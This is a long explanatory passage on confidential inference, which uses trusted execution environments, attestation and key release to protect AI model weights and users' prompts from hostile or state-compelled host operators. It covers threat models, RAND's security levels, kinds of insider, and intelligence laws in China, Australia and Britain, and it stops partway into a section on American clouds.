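# Running AI models on servers whose operator may be hostile or under state compulsion

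## Hosted AI models and the parties who do not trust each other

Confidential inference is a way of running an AI model so that the company operating the servers cannot read the model, its users' data, or both. "Inference" means using a trained model to compute an answer to a prompt. Most people and firms do this on machines that belong to somebody else, and whoever runs a machine can normally read anything it is processing. Confidential inference uses special processor features to prevent this. Its designers assume that the operator may be hostile, whether because someone has hacked or bribed it or because a government has ordered it to cooperate.

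A hosted model involves three parties. The model owner trained the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The data owner is the user or customer whose prompts and outputs pass through the model. The host operator runs the machines, and may be a cloud company, a data centre, or a customer that insists on keeping the model in its own building.

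Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, sets out what each party wants. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the layout of the computation) from the data owner and the host operator. The data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the model owner and the host operator. The host operator wants to be able to assure both of them that it cannot see what they are hiding. A single leak is enough for the model owner to lose everything. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a thief with the weights can run the model without restrictions, strip out its safety measures and retrain it for harmful ends, for a trivial fraction of the original training cost.

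### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Companies have for years encrypted stored files (data "at rest") and network traffic (data "in transit"), but this leaves data "in use" unprotected. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the gap from a business customer's perspective. The protection disappears when the model processes the prompt, which then sits in memory as plain text.

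The server has to decrypt the weights and the prompt before it can compute with them. A layer of a language model multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, derived from the prompt. The chip needs the actual values of both to calculate Wx, because under an ordinary cipher the product of an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 has no usable relation to 15. The decrypted numbers therefore sit in memory, within reach of the operating system, the cloud company's administrative tools and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones.

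Fully homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers, does preserve arithmetic, and in 2026 it works for small models at low speed. On 30 November, Belfort released an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It needs eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, according to De Poorter (2026), *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens (fragments of words) per second, for one user at a time, with at most 513 tokens for prompt and answer together. Work of this kind also doesn't help a model owner who wants to hide the weights from the host. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that the server holds the weights unencrypted, and encrypts only the user's side.

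### A model in a foreign data centre

Confidential inference lets the chip decrypt data in an isolated environment. For example, a model owner may want to serve its model from a data centre abroad, where a local company owns and staffs the machines. The owner encrypts the weights in its own country and sends only the encrypted file. The local staff can copy the file, but they can't use it without the key. However, a machine in the data centre must receive the key before the model can answer anyone.

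That machine contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties that a TEE needs. The hardware makes the TEE's memory unreadable from outside, even to the core of the operating system. It also disables debugging tools that would let an outsider pause the program or watch it run. Finally, the hardware can produce signed proof of which program is running. Engineers often call a TEE an "enclave", especially a small one around a single program. A TEE that holds a whole virtual computer is called a confidential virtual machine.

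Inside the TEE, the data centre starts a small program, the loader, which will decrypt the weights, run the model and return the answers. The loader is not secret, and it must not contain secrets, because anyone with the file could reverse-engineer it. As the loader starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software, a short value that changes if any byte of the software changes. The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed statement containing the measurement and a newly generated public key whose private half never leaves the TEE.

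The attestation goes to a key-release service, which in this example the model owner runs at home. The service checks that the signature traces back to a genuine chip and that the measurement matches the one the owner approved in advance. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it back. The foreign operator carries all these messages over its own network and can record them all, but only the TEE holds the private key needed to decrypt the weights' key.

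If the operator adds a line to the loader that writes the decrypted weights to disk, the loader's hash changes and the service withholds the key. The service also withholds the key if the operator runs the genuine loader on an ordinary server to try to read its memory, because that server has no TEE to sign an attestation. But if the owner has approved a loader with a bug that can leak the weights, the measurement still matches and the service releases the key, because a measurement only identifies the software. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the loader's source code.

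In September 2026, the confidential-computing company Opaque released an open standard close to this example, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that Opaque ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program on synthetic attestations, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptography. Pogorelec also points to a limit that more testing would not remove, which is that an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip can forge an attestation with a valid signature. Anthropic has since bought Opaque, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*.

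### Secret weights and secret prompts

The example so far protects the weights but may leave users' prompts exposed. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the user's software encrypts the prompt, but the host operator's front end decrypts it before passing it to the TEE, so the operator can read every prompt. To prevent this, the user's software has to check the attestation itself and then encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

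Operators also run open-weight models inside TEEs. Anybody may download the weights, but the prompts are still worth hiding.

| | Host can read prompts and answers | Host cannot read prompts and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Host can read weights** | Ordinary hosting | Open-weight model in a TEE with prompts encrypted all the way in; homomorphic encryption |
| **Host cannot read weights** | Encrypted weights released to a TEE, prompts decrypted at the operator's front end | Encrypted weights released to a TEE, prompts encrypted all the way in |

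Vendors are selling secrecy for the customer's data and secrecy for the model separately, so a buyer has to ask which one is on offer and whom it protects against. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, promises customers of its Model Vault that neither the cloud company nor Cohere can read their data. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can check that the software does not log or export anything. Opaque's standard, by contrast, "protects the model from the customer", according to Opaque's platform chief, Imran Siddique, quoted by Pogorelec.

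Protecting user data and protecting model weights also pose different engineering problems. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the post that accompanied the white paper, user data has to be readable both on the server that receives a request and turns its text into tokens and on the server that runs the model. The weights have to be readable only on the second. Prompts also come from thousands of outside devices, each of which needs some way to check what it is connecting to, whereas the weights come from one organisation that can set up the check once and with care. But the weights are a single long-lived secret, and no later fix helps after someone has copied them.

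The loader handles both parties' secrets in readable form. A user needs to see its code to be sure that it does not log prompts, but a model owner might object because code can reveal a model's design. The white paper proposes a generic loader that receives the architecture as encrypted data along with the weights, so the published code reveals nothing about either.

In a data centre abroad, prompts need at least as much protection as the model itself. An intelligence service may have little use for a copy of the model but be very interested in what a local ministry or newspaper types into it.

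### From processor enclaves to the 2025 white paper

TEEs are older than the AI systems that now need them. Arm's TrustZone arrived in 2004. Server versions followed with Intel's SGX in 2015 and AMD's SEV in 2017, and successors that protect whole virtual machines reached the large clouds in the early 2020s. All of these protected only the central processor (CPU), but most of a language model's computation runs on accelerators such as GPUs. A TEE that covers only the CPU leaves the model's weights readable in the GPU's memory.

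NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with built-in confidential computing. The feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. According to elsiejang1, who heard this at an industry workshop in October 2025, NVIDIA had started the research about six years earlier because one customer asked for it.

In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights. It defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing where it is available. RAND also called for the trusted execution environment (TEE) to withstand physical attack, and noted that the GPUs of the time did not.

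In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, published the joint white paper. It turns RAND's recommendation into a reference design with three parts: the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the weights beforehand, and the environment where engineers build the loader. The paper leaves out training and warns that a careless backup of the weights elsewhere would defeat the system. The idea has since moved towards products. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

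The white paper's central assumption is that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine it runs on, the network around it and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker may have gained this control by hacking or through an insider. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as attackers.

This is not absolute. The white paper takes its goal from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that wants to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends partly on the attacker's budget, and a state that badly wants a frontier model can spend far more than a criminal who hopes to sell it. The white paper also calls for guarantees from the service provider, including that nobody has leaked the private key at the root of the attestations. So the design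 is meant to protect the data from the host operator, but it still depends on the operator or its suppliers for the hardware that provides this protection.

### The compelled insider

A compelled insider is an employee, contractor or company that a state orders to use its legitimate access on the state's behalf, often in secret. The white paper covers insider threats in general without singling out compelled insiders. elsiejang1 argues that a model owner would need the same architecture in a country whose intelligence services might force local staff or operators to cooperate.

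This is becoming a practical concern. Since July 2025, American policy has promoted exporting complete AI systems, including models, to partner countries. Pogorelec reports that customers are also pressing AI developers to run frontier models on infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign" clouds within a country's borders.

Cryptographic protections work the same way whether an insider is malicious or legally compelled. A key-release service that receives the wrong measurement withholds the key, whether the loader was altered by a thief or by a loyal technician acting under a court order. Most other safeguards against insiders depend on motive. Background checks look for people who might become disloyal, but a compelled insider may be honest and obeying the law. Rules that require two people to approve a sensitive action assume that the two would not collude, but an order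 addressed to the company can bind both of them. A host operator can dismiss a spy it discovers but has no such remedy against a government, and the law may forbid it to tell the model owner that anything has happened. The extent of these powers varies by country.

Defending against a compelled insider therefore depends more on the TEE than defending against an ordinary one, because fewer other safeguards would catch a TEE failure. The insider also works where the protection is weakest. In its post, Anthropic said that the features for sharing encrypted memory between a server and an accelerator were not yet well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. In the example of the foreign data centre, the local company's own staff control both.

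## Listing what a hostile host can do

A host operator that turns hostile, or is ordered to act that way, can log in to machines, replace firmware, choose which server runs the model and let visitors into the building. A useful threat model lists each of these powers and what would stop it. It has to describe the machines and contracts actually in use, because the same chip can protect a model well in one arrangement and badly in another.

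The table below rates the defences against ten powers of the host in the previous section's foreign data centre, where a local company runs the machines and the model owner releases the key from its home country. "Defended" means that hardware or cryptography keeps the weights and prompts secret even if all the host's staff cooperate with the attacker. "Partly" means that the defence stops the obvious attack but there are known ways around it. "Undefended" means that secrecy depends on somebody's honesty, or on guards and contracts. The last row concerns keeping the service running rather than secrecy.

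| Power | Example of hostile use | Rating | What the rating depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote administration | Log in to the host and copy the model's memory | Defended | The owner checks attestations, and the protected machine accepts no logins |
| Control of the hypervisor | Feed the virtual machine false data and watch its timing | Partly | The software inside has to withstand hostile inputs |
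| Firmware updates | Load an old version with a known hole | Partly | The key-release service has to refuse old versions |
| Network and storage | Copy the encrypted weights and keep them | Defended | The copy becomes readable if the key or the cipher ever fails |
| Scheduling | Send the model to a server with spying equipment attached | Partly | An attestation identifies a genuine chip but not the building it is in |
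| Physical access | Record the traffic between processor and memory | Undefended | Guards and locks, which the host controls |
| Administration of keys | Approve a loader that leaks the weights | Undefended | The honesty of the administrators, whom the owner can at least keep abroad |
| Building the software | Slip a leak into the loader before anyone measures it | Partly | Other parties can rebuild the loader from its source and compare |
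| Supplying the chips | Keep a copy of a chip's signing key | Undefended | The maker, and everyone who handles the hardware before installation |
| Switching the machine off | Stop the service | Undefended | The operator's willingness to keep it running |

The first rating holds only for a thorough installation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) sorts deployments into three levels. At Level 1, a customer runs its software in a confidential virtual machine but nobody checks the attestations, so the data would still be released if the host moved the work to an unprotected machine. The Consortium does not count this as confidential computing. At Level 2, a key service checks the virtual machine but not the programs inside it, and an administrator may still be able to log in and change them. Level 3 also measures the application and removes the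 logins, which restrains the model owner's own engineers too. They lose much of their logging, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Even at Level 3, the measurement mainly describes the software at launch and would not reveal a later break-in.

The hypervisor is harder to defend against because operating systems were originally designed to trust the machine beneath them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the traditional attacker as someone working from an ordinary program, or from outside through a network or USB port. In a confidential virtual machine, the attacker is beneath the operating system and supplies the virtual disks and network cards it relies on.

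France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more pessimistic than the table. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. ANSSI tells users worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or run their own hardware, and recommends confidential computing as an extra layer. This is compatible with a "defended" rating for ordinary remote administration, because a targeted attack would combine several rows of the table. For example, a host could use its control over scheduling, which looks harmless by itself, to move the model onto the one server with a recording device on its memory. The key-release service might not notice, because attestations do not reveal who operates a machine, a limitation described in *Narrowing the Gap between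 TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025). A planner should therefore go through the list a second time, looking for pairs of powers that are worse together.

### Three published scopes

Vendors and standards bodies publish their own lists of what they defend against. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic takes its aim of making attacks uneconomic from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The Consortium adds that this aim assumes certain kinds of attacker, and that nation states may weigh the costs differently. The white paper omits that caveat, although its attacker has complete control outside the TEE. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a 2026 reference design for running other companies' models on a customer's servers, is the most specific about what it excludes.

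| | Confidential Computing Consortium | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host software and administrators | Included | Included | Included |
| Physical attack | Basic attacks included, invasive ones excluded | A risk in the components, possibly excluded | Excluded |
| Side channels | Assumes that no exploitable ones exist | A risk in the components, possibly excluded | Excluded |
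| Dishonest key-release administrator | Attacks on attestation protocols included | Included, as a risk for the designer to manage | Excluded |
| Tampering by the chip supplier | Crude changes included, tampering at manufacture excluded | A risk in the components, possibly excluded | Not listed |
| Switching the machine off | Excluded | Outside the paper's goals | Excluded |

A threat model that gives the host "complete control outside the TEE" can still exclude some attacks the host could carry out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class physical attacks and side channels as "systemic" risks, meaning flaws in components that a designer buys from others, and they acknowledge that some of these fall outside the threat model. For such risks, they advise watching for disclosed flaws and installing patches quickly. That works for a software bug but may not for a weakness in how the chip encrypts its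 memory.

The Consortium's list includes monitoring of the bus, the wiring that carries data between processor and memory. But Intel and AMD both exclude attacks by a device placed on that wiring, as an employee of the blockchain company Ritual reports in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A buyer who relied on the Consortium's list would expect a protection that the manufacturers do not offer.

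NVIDIA also publishes a table of seven parties, listing what each is trusted to do and what it must never receive. The arrangement keeps any one party from having both the machine and the key. The platform operator, which is the host, is trusted to keep the service available, launch the virtual machine correctly and roll out firmware, but never receives readable weights or keys. The model provider defines the approved software and has no access to the customer's infrastructure or logs. The customer decides what data may enter the service and never sees the weights. The key-release authority enforces the release policy and by default administers no machines. The supplier of the confidential-computing software must implement it correctly and patch it, and holds no production keys unless it also runs the key-release service. The other two parties are application developers and end users.

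### When the government gives the orders

A government can undo that separation by ordering the operator, the software supplier's local support team and a key administrator to work together, if all three are under its jurisdiction. It can also exploit the exclusions, which are reasonable for an ordinary business customer but seem less reasonable when the state is the attacker.

Excluding physical attack assumes that someone else keeps attackers away from the machines. The Consortium's 2026 paper acknowledges this dependence on data-centre security. But the guards work for the operator, and a government can order the operator to admit government engineers. A hostile operator, or a government compelling one, is therefore unusually well placed to carry out a physical attack.

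A side channel leaks information through something like power consumption, timing or a shared cache. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights notes that many experts think it infeasible to leak a whole model this way, because the weights are so large. A decryption key is tiny by comparison, and RAND gives the theft of a key as an example of how a side channel could still undo the protection. A cooperating host could collect measurements for months on machines it owns, with no risk that security staff will interrupt.

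Excluding the key-release administrator matters most where that person lives in the host country, because the government could get the weights by giving that one person an order, without any equipment. An administrator who approves a leaking loader sets off no alarm, because the loader then matches the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the weights, and that a cloud company hosting the key service could bypass its policies.

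NVIDIA also excludes a malicious software image supplied by the model provider. This gap exposes users rather than the model owner. A foreign customer may worry about orders from the model owner's government as much as the owner worries about orders from the host's government.

The host's ability to switch the machine off gives a government leverage. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for software that spreads work across many servers, notes that the operator can still delete the workload, block its network or refuse to schedule it. None of these actions reveals a secret, but a government could threaten any of them unless the owner grants access, and an owner with many local customers might give way.

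A compromised chip supply is less of a worry in most host countries. ANSSI groups the manufacturer with attackers who have a very high power to coerce suppliers, and treats them all as out of scope. A government with no chip maker under its jurisdiction lacks this power, but it may still be able to intercept servers on their way to the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count tampering before installation among the supply-chain risks.

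### RAND's attackers and security levels

The scopes describe what the technology is meant to do, but the defence a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND's 2024 framework, the usual yardstick, lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including software exploits, stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence. Most have real precedents. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

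Each security level is the protection needed against the matching class:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target.
- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can each run more than 100 of them a year.
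- **SL5** should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful. RAND judged this level unachievable in 2024.

The scores are rough averages of opinion. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about criminals and much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

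SL3 covers some insiders, but not staff under state orders, who combine an employee's access with the resources of OC4 or OC5. RAND's human-intelligence category fits them better. Its five vectors are bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, financial or legal leverage over an organisation, and access approved by the organisation's leaders. RAND's example of the last is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI used with court authorisation around 2000. Recruiters can also lie about whom they represent, so an employee may help a state without knowing it.

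Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND expects organisations to find it significantly harder to defend themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. Defences that meet SL4 at the model owner's headquarters may therefore fall short of it when the owner installs the same equipment in a data centre abroad.

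At SL4, RAND makes three demands of a TEE:

1. It has to withstand physical attack.
2. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and be stored only there.
3. The TEE may run only code that people have specified in advance, audited and signed, and this code may output nothing except the model's responses.

The example data centre can meet the third demand if the owner audits the loader thoroughly. It fails the first because NVIDIA's 2026 design still does not cover physical attack. RAND had noted two years earlier that GPUs lacked this protection. It fails the second because its key comes from a service outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the second demand as effectively requiring a key service inside the TEE, which they say is hard to build where the enclave has no persistent storage. A TEE that met all three demands would still be only part of SL4, which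 also calls for hardware limits on how much data can leave and four independent layers of security.

The levels remain in use, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* presents them as a guide for security teams and policymakers. Besides the 2025 white paper, a draft standard now extends them by developing SL5. RAND has also issued a broader online security guide, but its appendix, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is mainly a directory of products and further reading and is a poor substitute for the 2024 report. The appendix repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof even to someone with physical access, which contradicts RAND's earlier finding on GPUs and the chip makers' own exclusions.

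### Four kinds of insider

Security teams often treat "the insider" as one problem. The defences that work depend heavily on why the person is helping.

| Insider | Access | Secrecy | Persistence | Response to deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | Whatever the job provides | Hides nothing, and may report the mistake | Until someone corrects the mistake | Training and technical limits help more than threats |
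| Bribed | The job's access, and perhaps a little more | Hides from employer and colleagues | While the money continues | Strong, because getting caught costs more than the bribe is worth |
| Ideological | May have taken the job to get access | Hides, sometimes for years | Can last a whole career | Weak, because the person accepts the risk |
| Compelled | Whatever the state can order from any employee, or from the whole company | The law may require secrecy, and managers may help to keep it | As long as the order stands, whoever holds the job | Often reversed, because refusal brings the punishment |

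The categories overlap. Ana Montes, whom RAND cites, spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI claimed he spied only for money, though people who knew him suspected other motives too. Extortion falls between bribery and compulsion because the victim acts under threat but has no legal duty to obey.

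Vetting can catch some of the first three, since a background check may turn up debts, hostile contacts or a record of carelessness. A compelled insider has no motive until the order comes, perhaps years after being vetted. More frequent checks would not help much, because the state can choose an employee who has already passed.

A technician who considers a bribe weighs the money against the chance of prison, so the employer can deter him by monitoring more closely or promising to prosecute. Such threats work less well against a lawful order, because the technician also faces a penalty for refusing it. The model owner can threaten dismissal or a lawsuit, but the state can threaten prison, and its courts would hear the lawsuit. If the technician is dismissed, the state can give the same order to his successor.

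Colleagues are also less likely to detect an insider who is acting under compulsion. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A compelled technician may show no such signs, and may be working openly with a manager's approval. At SL4, RAND advises staff who suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official to report it outside the organisation, for example to the FBI, but in the host country the equivalent agency may have ordered the access.

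The remaining option is to limit what local staff can hand over. If no one in the country can approve a loader or release a key, an order to do either will fail even if the recipient is willing to obey.

### Raising the cost or removing the host

Some people who build these systems reject the goal of removing the host from the trust boundary. Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's virtual-machine firmware open to inspection before joining Apple in 2025, calls it a bad threat model because no security layer has ever been bulletproof. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Glaze describing the technology's purpose as making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A cloud company also has a reason not to steal from customers, since a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

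Confidential inference currently makes it harder to copy a model secretly, which is close to the Consortium's stated aim. An operator who receives a legal demand can quietly copy an unprotected model. If the model runs under confidential inference, an attacker may have to bring equipment into the building, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results. More people would then know about the operation and might disclose it.

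The post's author agrees that well-guarded data centres are valuable but replies that the cost argument holds for one provider in one legal and business setting and may fail elsewhere. The local operator of the example data centre has few foreign customers, so it has less reputation to lose than Google, and if the law forbids disclosure, the whistleblower is the one who faces prosecution. The attack itself may also be cheap. The author estimates that the equipment for the attacks researchers demonstrated in 2025 costs about $1,000, so most of the expense lies in getting past the guards, and a government can order them to step aside.

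A state that wants a company's records has to keep spending money to collect them, but it needs to steal the model's weights only once. RAND adds that once a state has the tools, each further attack costs far less than the price of developing them would suggest.

The same source also describes a scenario in which a government compels both the operator and the chip maker. The operator would record the encrypted data and the maker would hand over the keys built into its chips, which together would defeat the TEE. The source calls the second part speculative because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep those keys. The scenario also requires the operator and the chip maker to be subject to the same legal process, which is more plausible for the United States than for most countries that might host an American model.

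Glaze's objection is a good reason not to promise customers a guarantee, but designers should still assume a hostile host, because doing so forces them to find the powers the host would still have. The cost argument then helps the owner decide whether those powers are tolerable. For each one, the owner can estimate how much this particular government would have to spend, how many people it would have to involve and whether anyone abroad would notice. If the government would only have to send a letter to one local administrator, encrypting the memory has made that power almost no harder to use, and the owner should move it out of the country before sending the weights in.

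## Finding out whom the local state can compel

To decide which powers to move out of a country, a model owner has to know who in that country can receive an order. The search should start with people and turn to statutes afterwards. For the example data centre, the list includes the technician who services the machines, the model owner's local subsidiary if it has one, the company that owns the building, the parent company abroad, the administrator who approves loaders, and the chip maker. Beside each entry the owner notes where the person or firm is based, its nationality, and which of the host's powers it holds. The owner then needs a local lawyer to answer four questions:

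1. Which of these people can the state order to help? This may depend on citizenship, on where a firm does business, or merely on whether it has customers in the country.
2. What can the order demand? It might be records, access to premises or machines, a technical change, or silence.
3. Who reviews the order, and can the recipient get a ruling before complying?
4. Whom may the recipient tell? The answer may differ for a lawyer, an employer and a foreign customer.

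With confidential inference, an order for records yields mostly encrypted copies, so the planner should look most closely at the state's powers to demand access or a technical change.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The National People's Congress last amended the law on 27 April 2018, according to Du and Yu (2020).

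Articles 16 and 17 get less attention but matter at least as much to a data centre. Officers with the right approval and papers may enter restricted premises, question people and examine files. They may also requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment there. A guard who turned them away could be detained for up to 15 days for obstruction, or prosecuted. The law has no explicit provision for recording devices on memory wiring, but the power to install equipment in a requisitioned building looks broad enough to cover them.

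Scholars disagree about how much article 7 adds. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads it as a shift from defence to offence. Earlier security laws required people to prevent espionage, while this one requires them to help collect intelligence. Tanner finds no stated right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Article 27 lets people report abuses, though perhaps only to the agencies themselves. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubts that the drafters meant article 7 to require active spying. The law punishes obstruction but sets no penalty for failing to help, and intelligence work must comply with other laws, including the personal data law. Article 11 also describes the intelligence to be collected as information about foreign-linked threats to China.

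The dispute changes little for a technician in a Chinese data centre, since Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. It matters more when the owner has to work out which companies and which people abroad the law covers. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner reads this as a softening, although officers could still approach a firm's staff as individual citizens. Carlsson (2025), in a brief for Sweden's National China Centre titled *Kinas underrättelselag*, reads it as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation.

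On Carlsson's reading, the law covers a foreign company's Chinese branch but not its foreign parent. It also covers Chinese citizens living abroad and, arguably, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In 2018, Huawei submitted a law firm's opinion that the law does not cover those subsidiaries. A data centre in a third country could therefore fall under Chinese law through its ownership, so the model owner should trace the host's parent companies before signing.

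Screening staff by nationality is a poor defence against a state's power over its citizens abroad. It is unfair, and Carlsson points out that a state can put pressure on people of any nationality who have family or property within its reach. It is safer to design the system so that no single employee can release the weights.

The employee may also be unable to warn anyone. Leaking intelligence secrets carries the same range of penalties as obstruction. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, extends espionage to include illegally providing any data related to national security. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warns that these laws may compel Chinese nationals working for US firms in China to assist intelligence work.

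### Australia's assistance notices

Australia's law is much more precise. The Assistance and Access Act 2018 added Part 15 to the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. As in force in April 2025, Part 15 covers any firm that provides an online service with even one end user in Australia, and any corporation that makes, supplies, installs or maintains data processing devices for use there. The model owner, the data centre operator and the chip maker would all seem to qualify, wherever their head offices are.

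The list has no separate category for ordinary employees. However, the Australian Government's 2024 compilation of the statute governing ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, includes a section on making a "person with knowledge of a computer" help access data. So an owner can't assume that orders will go only to companies.

Agencies can seek a firm's help in three ways. A technical assistance request is voluntary and protects the firm from civil liability if it helps. A technical assistance notice is compulsory and is issued by the head of ASIO or of a police or anti-corruption agency. A technical capability notice can require a firm to build a new means of helping, and both the Attorney-General and the communications minister must approve it. The compulsory notices must concern national security or crimes punishable by three years or more in prison. Australia's foreign intelligence service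 can make voluntary requests on the ground of "national economic wellbeing", the most natural ground for copying a valuable model, but it cannot issue compulsory notices.

The help can include removing electronic protection the firm applied, explaining how a system works, installing software or equipment, giving access to a device, or substituting one service for another. Two limits on these powers favour confidential inference. A firm has to comply only "to the extent that the provider is capable of doing so", so a host without the key seems to break no law by failing to decrypt the weights. A notice also can't require a firm to create a "systemic weakness", which includes a new ability to decrypt.

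The second limit has a gap. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology, but the definition excludes a weakness introduced only into devices or software connected with a particular person. Suppose an agency wants a recording device on the server that answers a suspect's prompts. That server also holds the model's weights and other customers' prompts. The Act forbids a targeted weakness that creates a material risk of an *unauthorised* third party reading other people's secure information. The model owner would argue that the recorder creates this risk. The government could reply that its officers are authorised and will guard the device, and the Act does not clearly settle which argument would win.

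Review is stronger in Australia than in China. An agency can't use a notice to avoid getting a warrant that it would otherwise need. A firm that faces a capability notice can have a retired senior judge and a technical expert assess the notice first, and can challenge any compulsory notice in court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman or the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security is told of each request and notice, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026).

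Disclosing a notice, however, carries up to five years in prison, and the offence covers information about the "existence or nonexistence" of one. A data centre operator therefore couldn't safely promise to tell its foreign customer each month that it had received nothing. The operator may consult a lawyer, ask permission to disclose, and publish the total number of notices it received over a period of at least six months. A model owner's contract could require the operator to publish this total twice a year, which would at least show whether it had received any.

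The Act also gives most firms a defence if a notice requires them to do something in a foreign country that would break that country's law. This is a reason to keep the key administrator abroad, in a country whose law forbids handing over the weights. The defence does not cover acts inside the Australian data centre.

Agencies mostly ask companies for help rather than compel it. The Department of Home Affairs counted 58 voluntary requests and no compulsory notices in 2024–25, compared with 60 requests and two notices the year before. Homicide was the most common subject. These figures exclude the intelligence agencies, which are the ones a model owner would worry about, but they suggest that many companies help without an order. A host's promise to resist compulsion may therefore never apply.

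### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

A British minister can give a telecommunications operator, a term that covers many online services, a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The firm must maintain the ability to assist with later warrants, and this can include removing encryption it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The firm can ask for a review, but a 2024 amendment forbids it to reduce the authorities' existing access during the review. The notice can go to a company outside Britain, and the recipient may not reveal it without the minister's permission.

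In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys Apple doesn't hold. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain later that month and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but press reports in October described a new notice, limited to British users. Since Apple can't confirm any of this, outsiders have to rely on the tribunal's rulings, leaks to the press and seeing whether Apple restores the feature.

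Encryption worked in this case in that Apple had no keys to hand over, so the government demanded a change to the design. A model owner should expect the same from any state that can order technical changes. Apple could refuse to build a way in and publicly withdraw the feature. A model owner with its key-release service abroad could similarly stop releasing keys to machines in that country, but a local host with custody of the keys would have no such choice.

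### European customers and American clouds

European customers ask the same questions about the United States. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened. Three very different American legal instruments dominate the debate.

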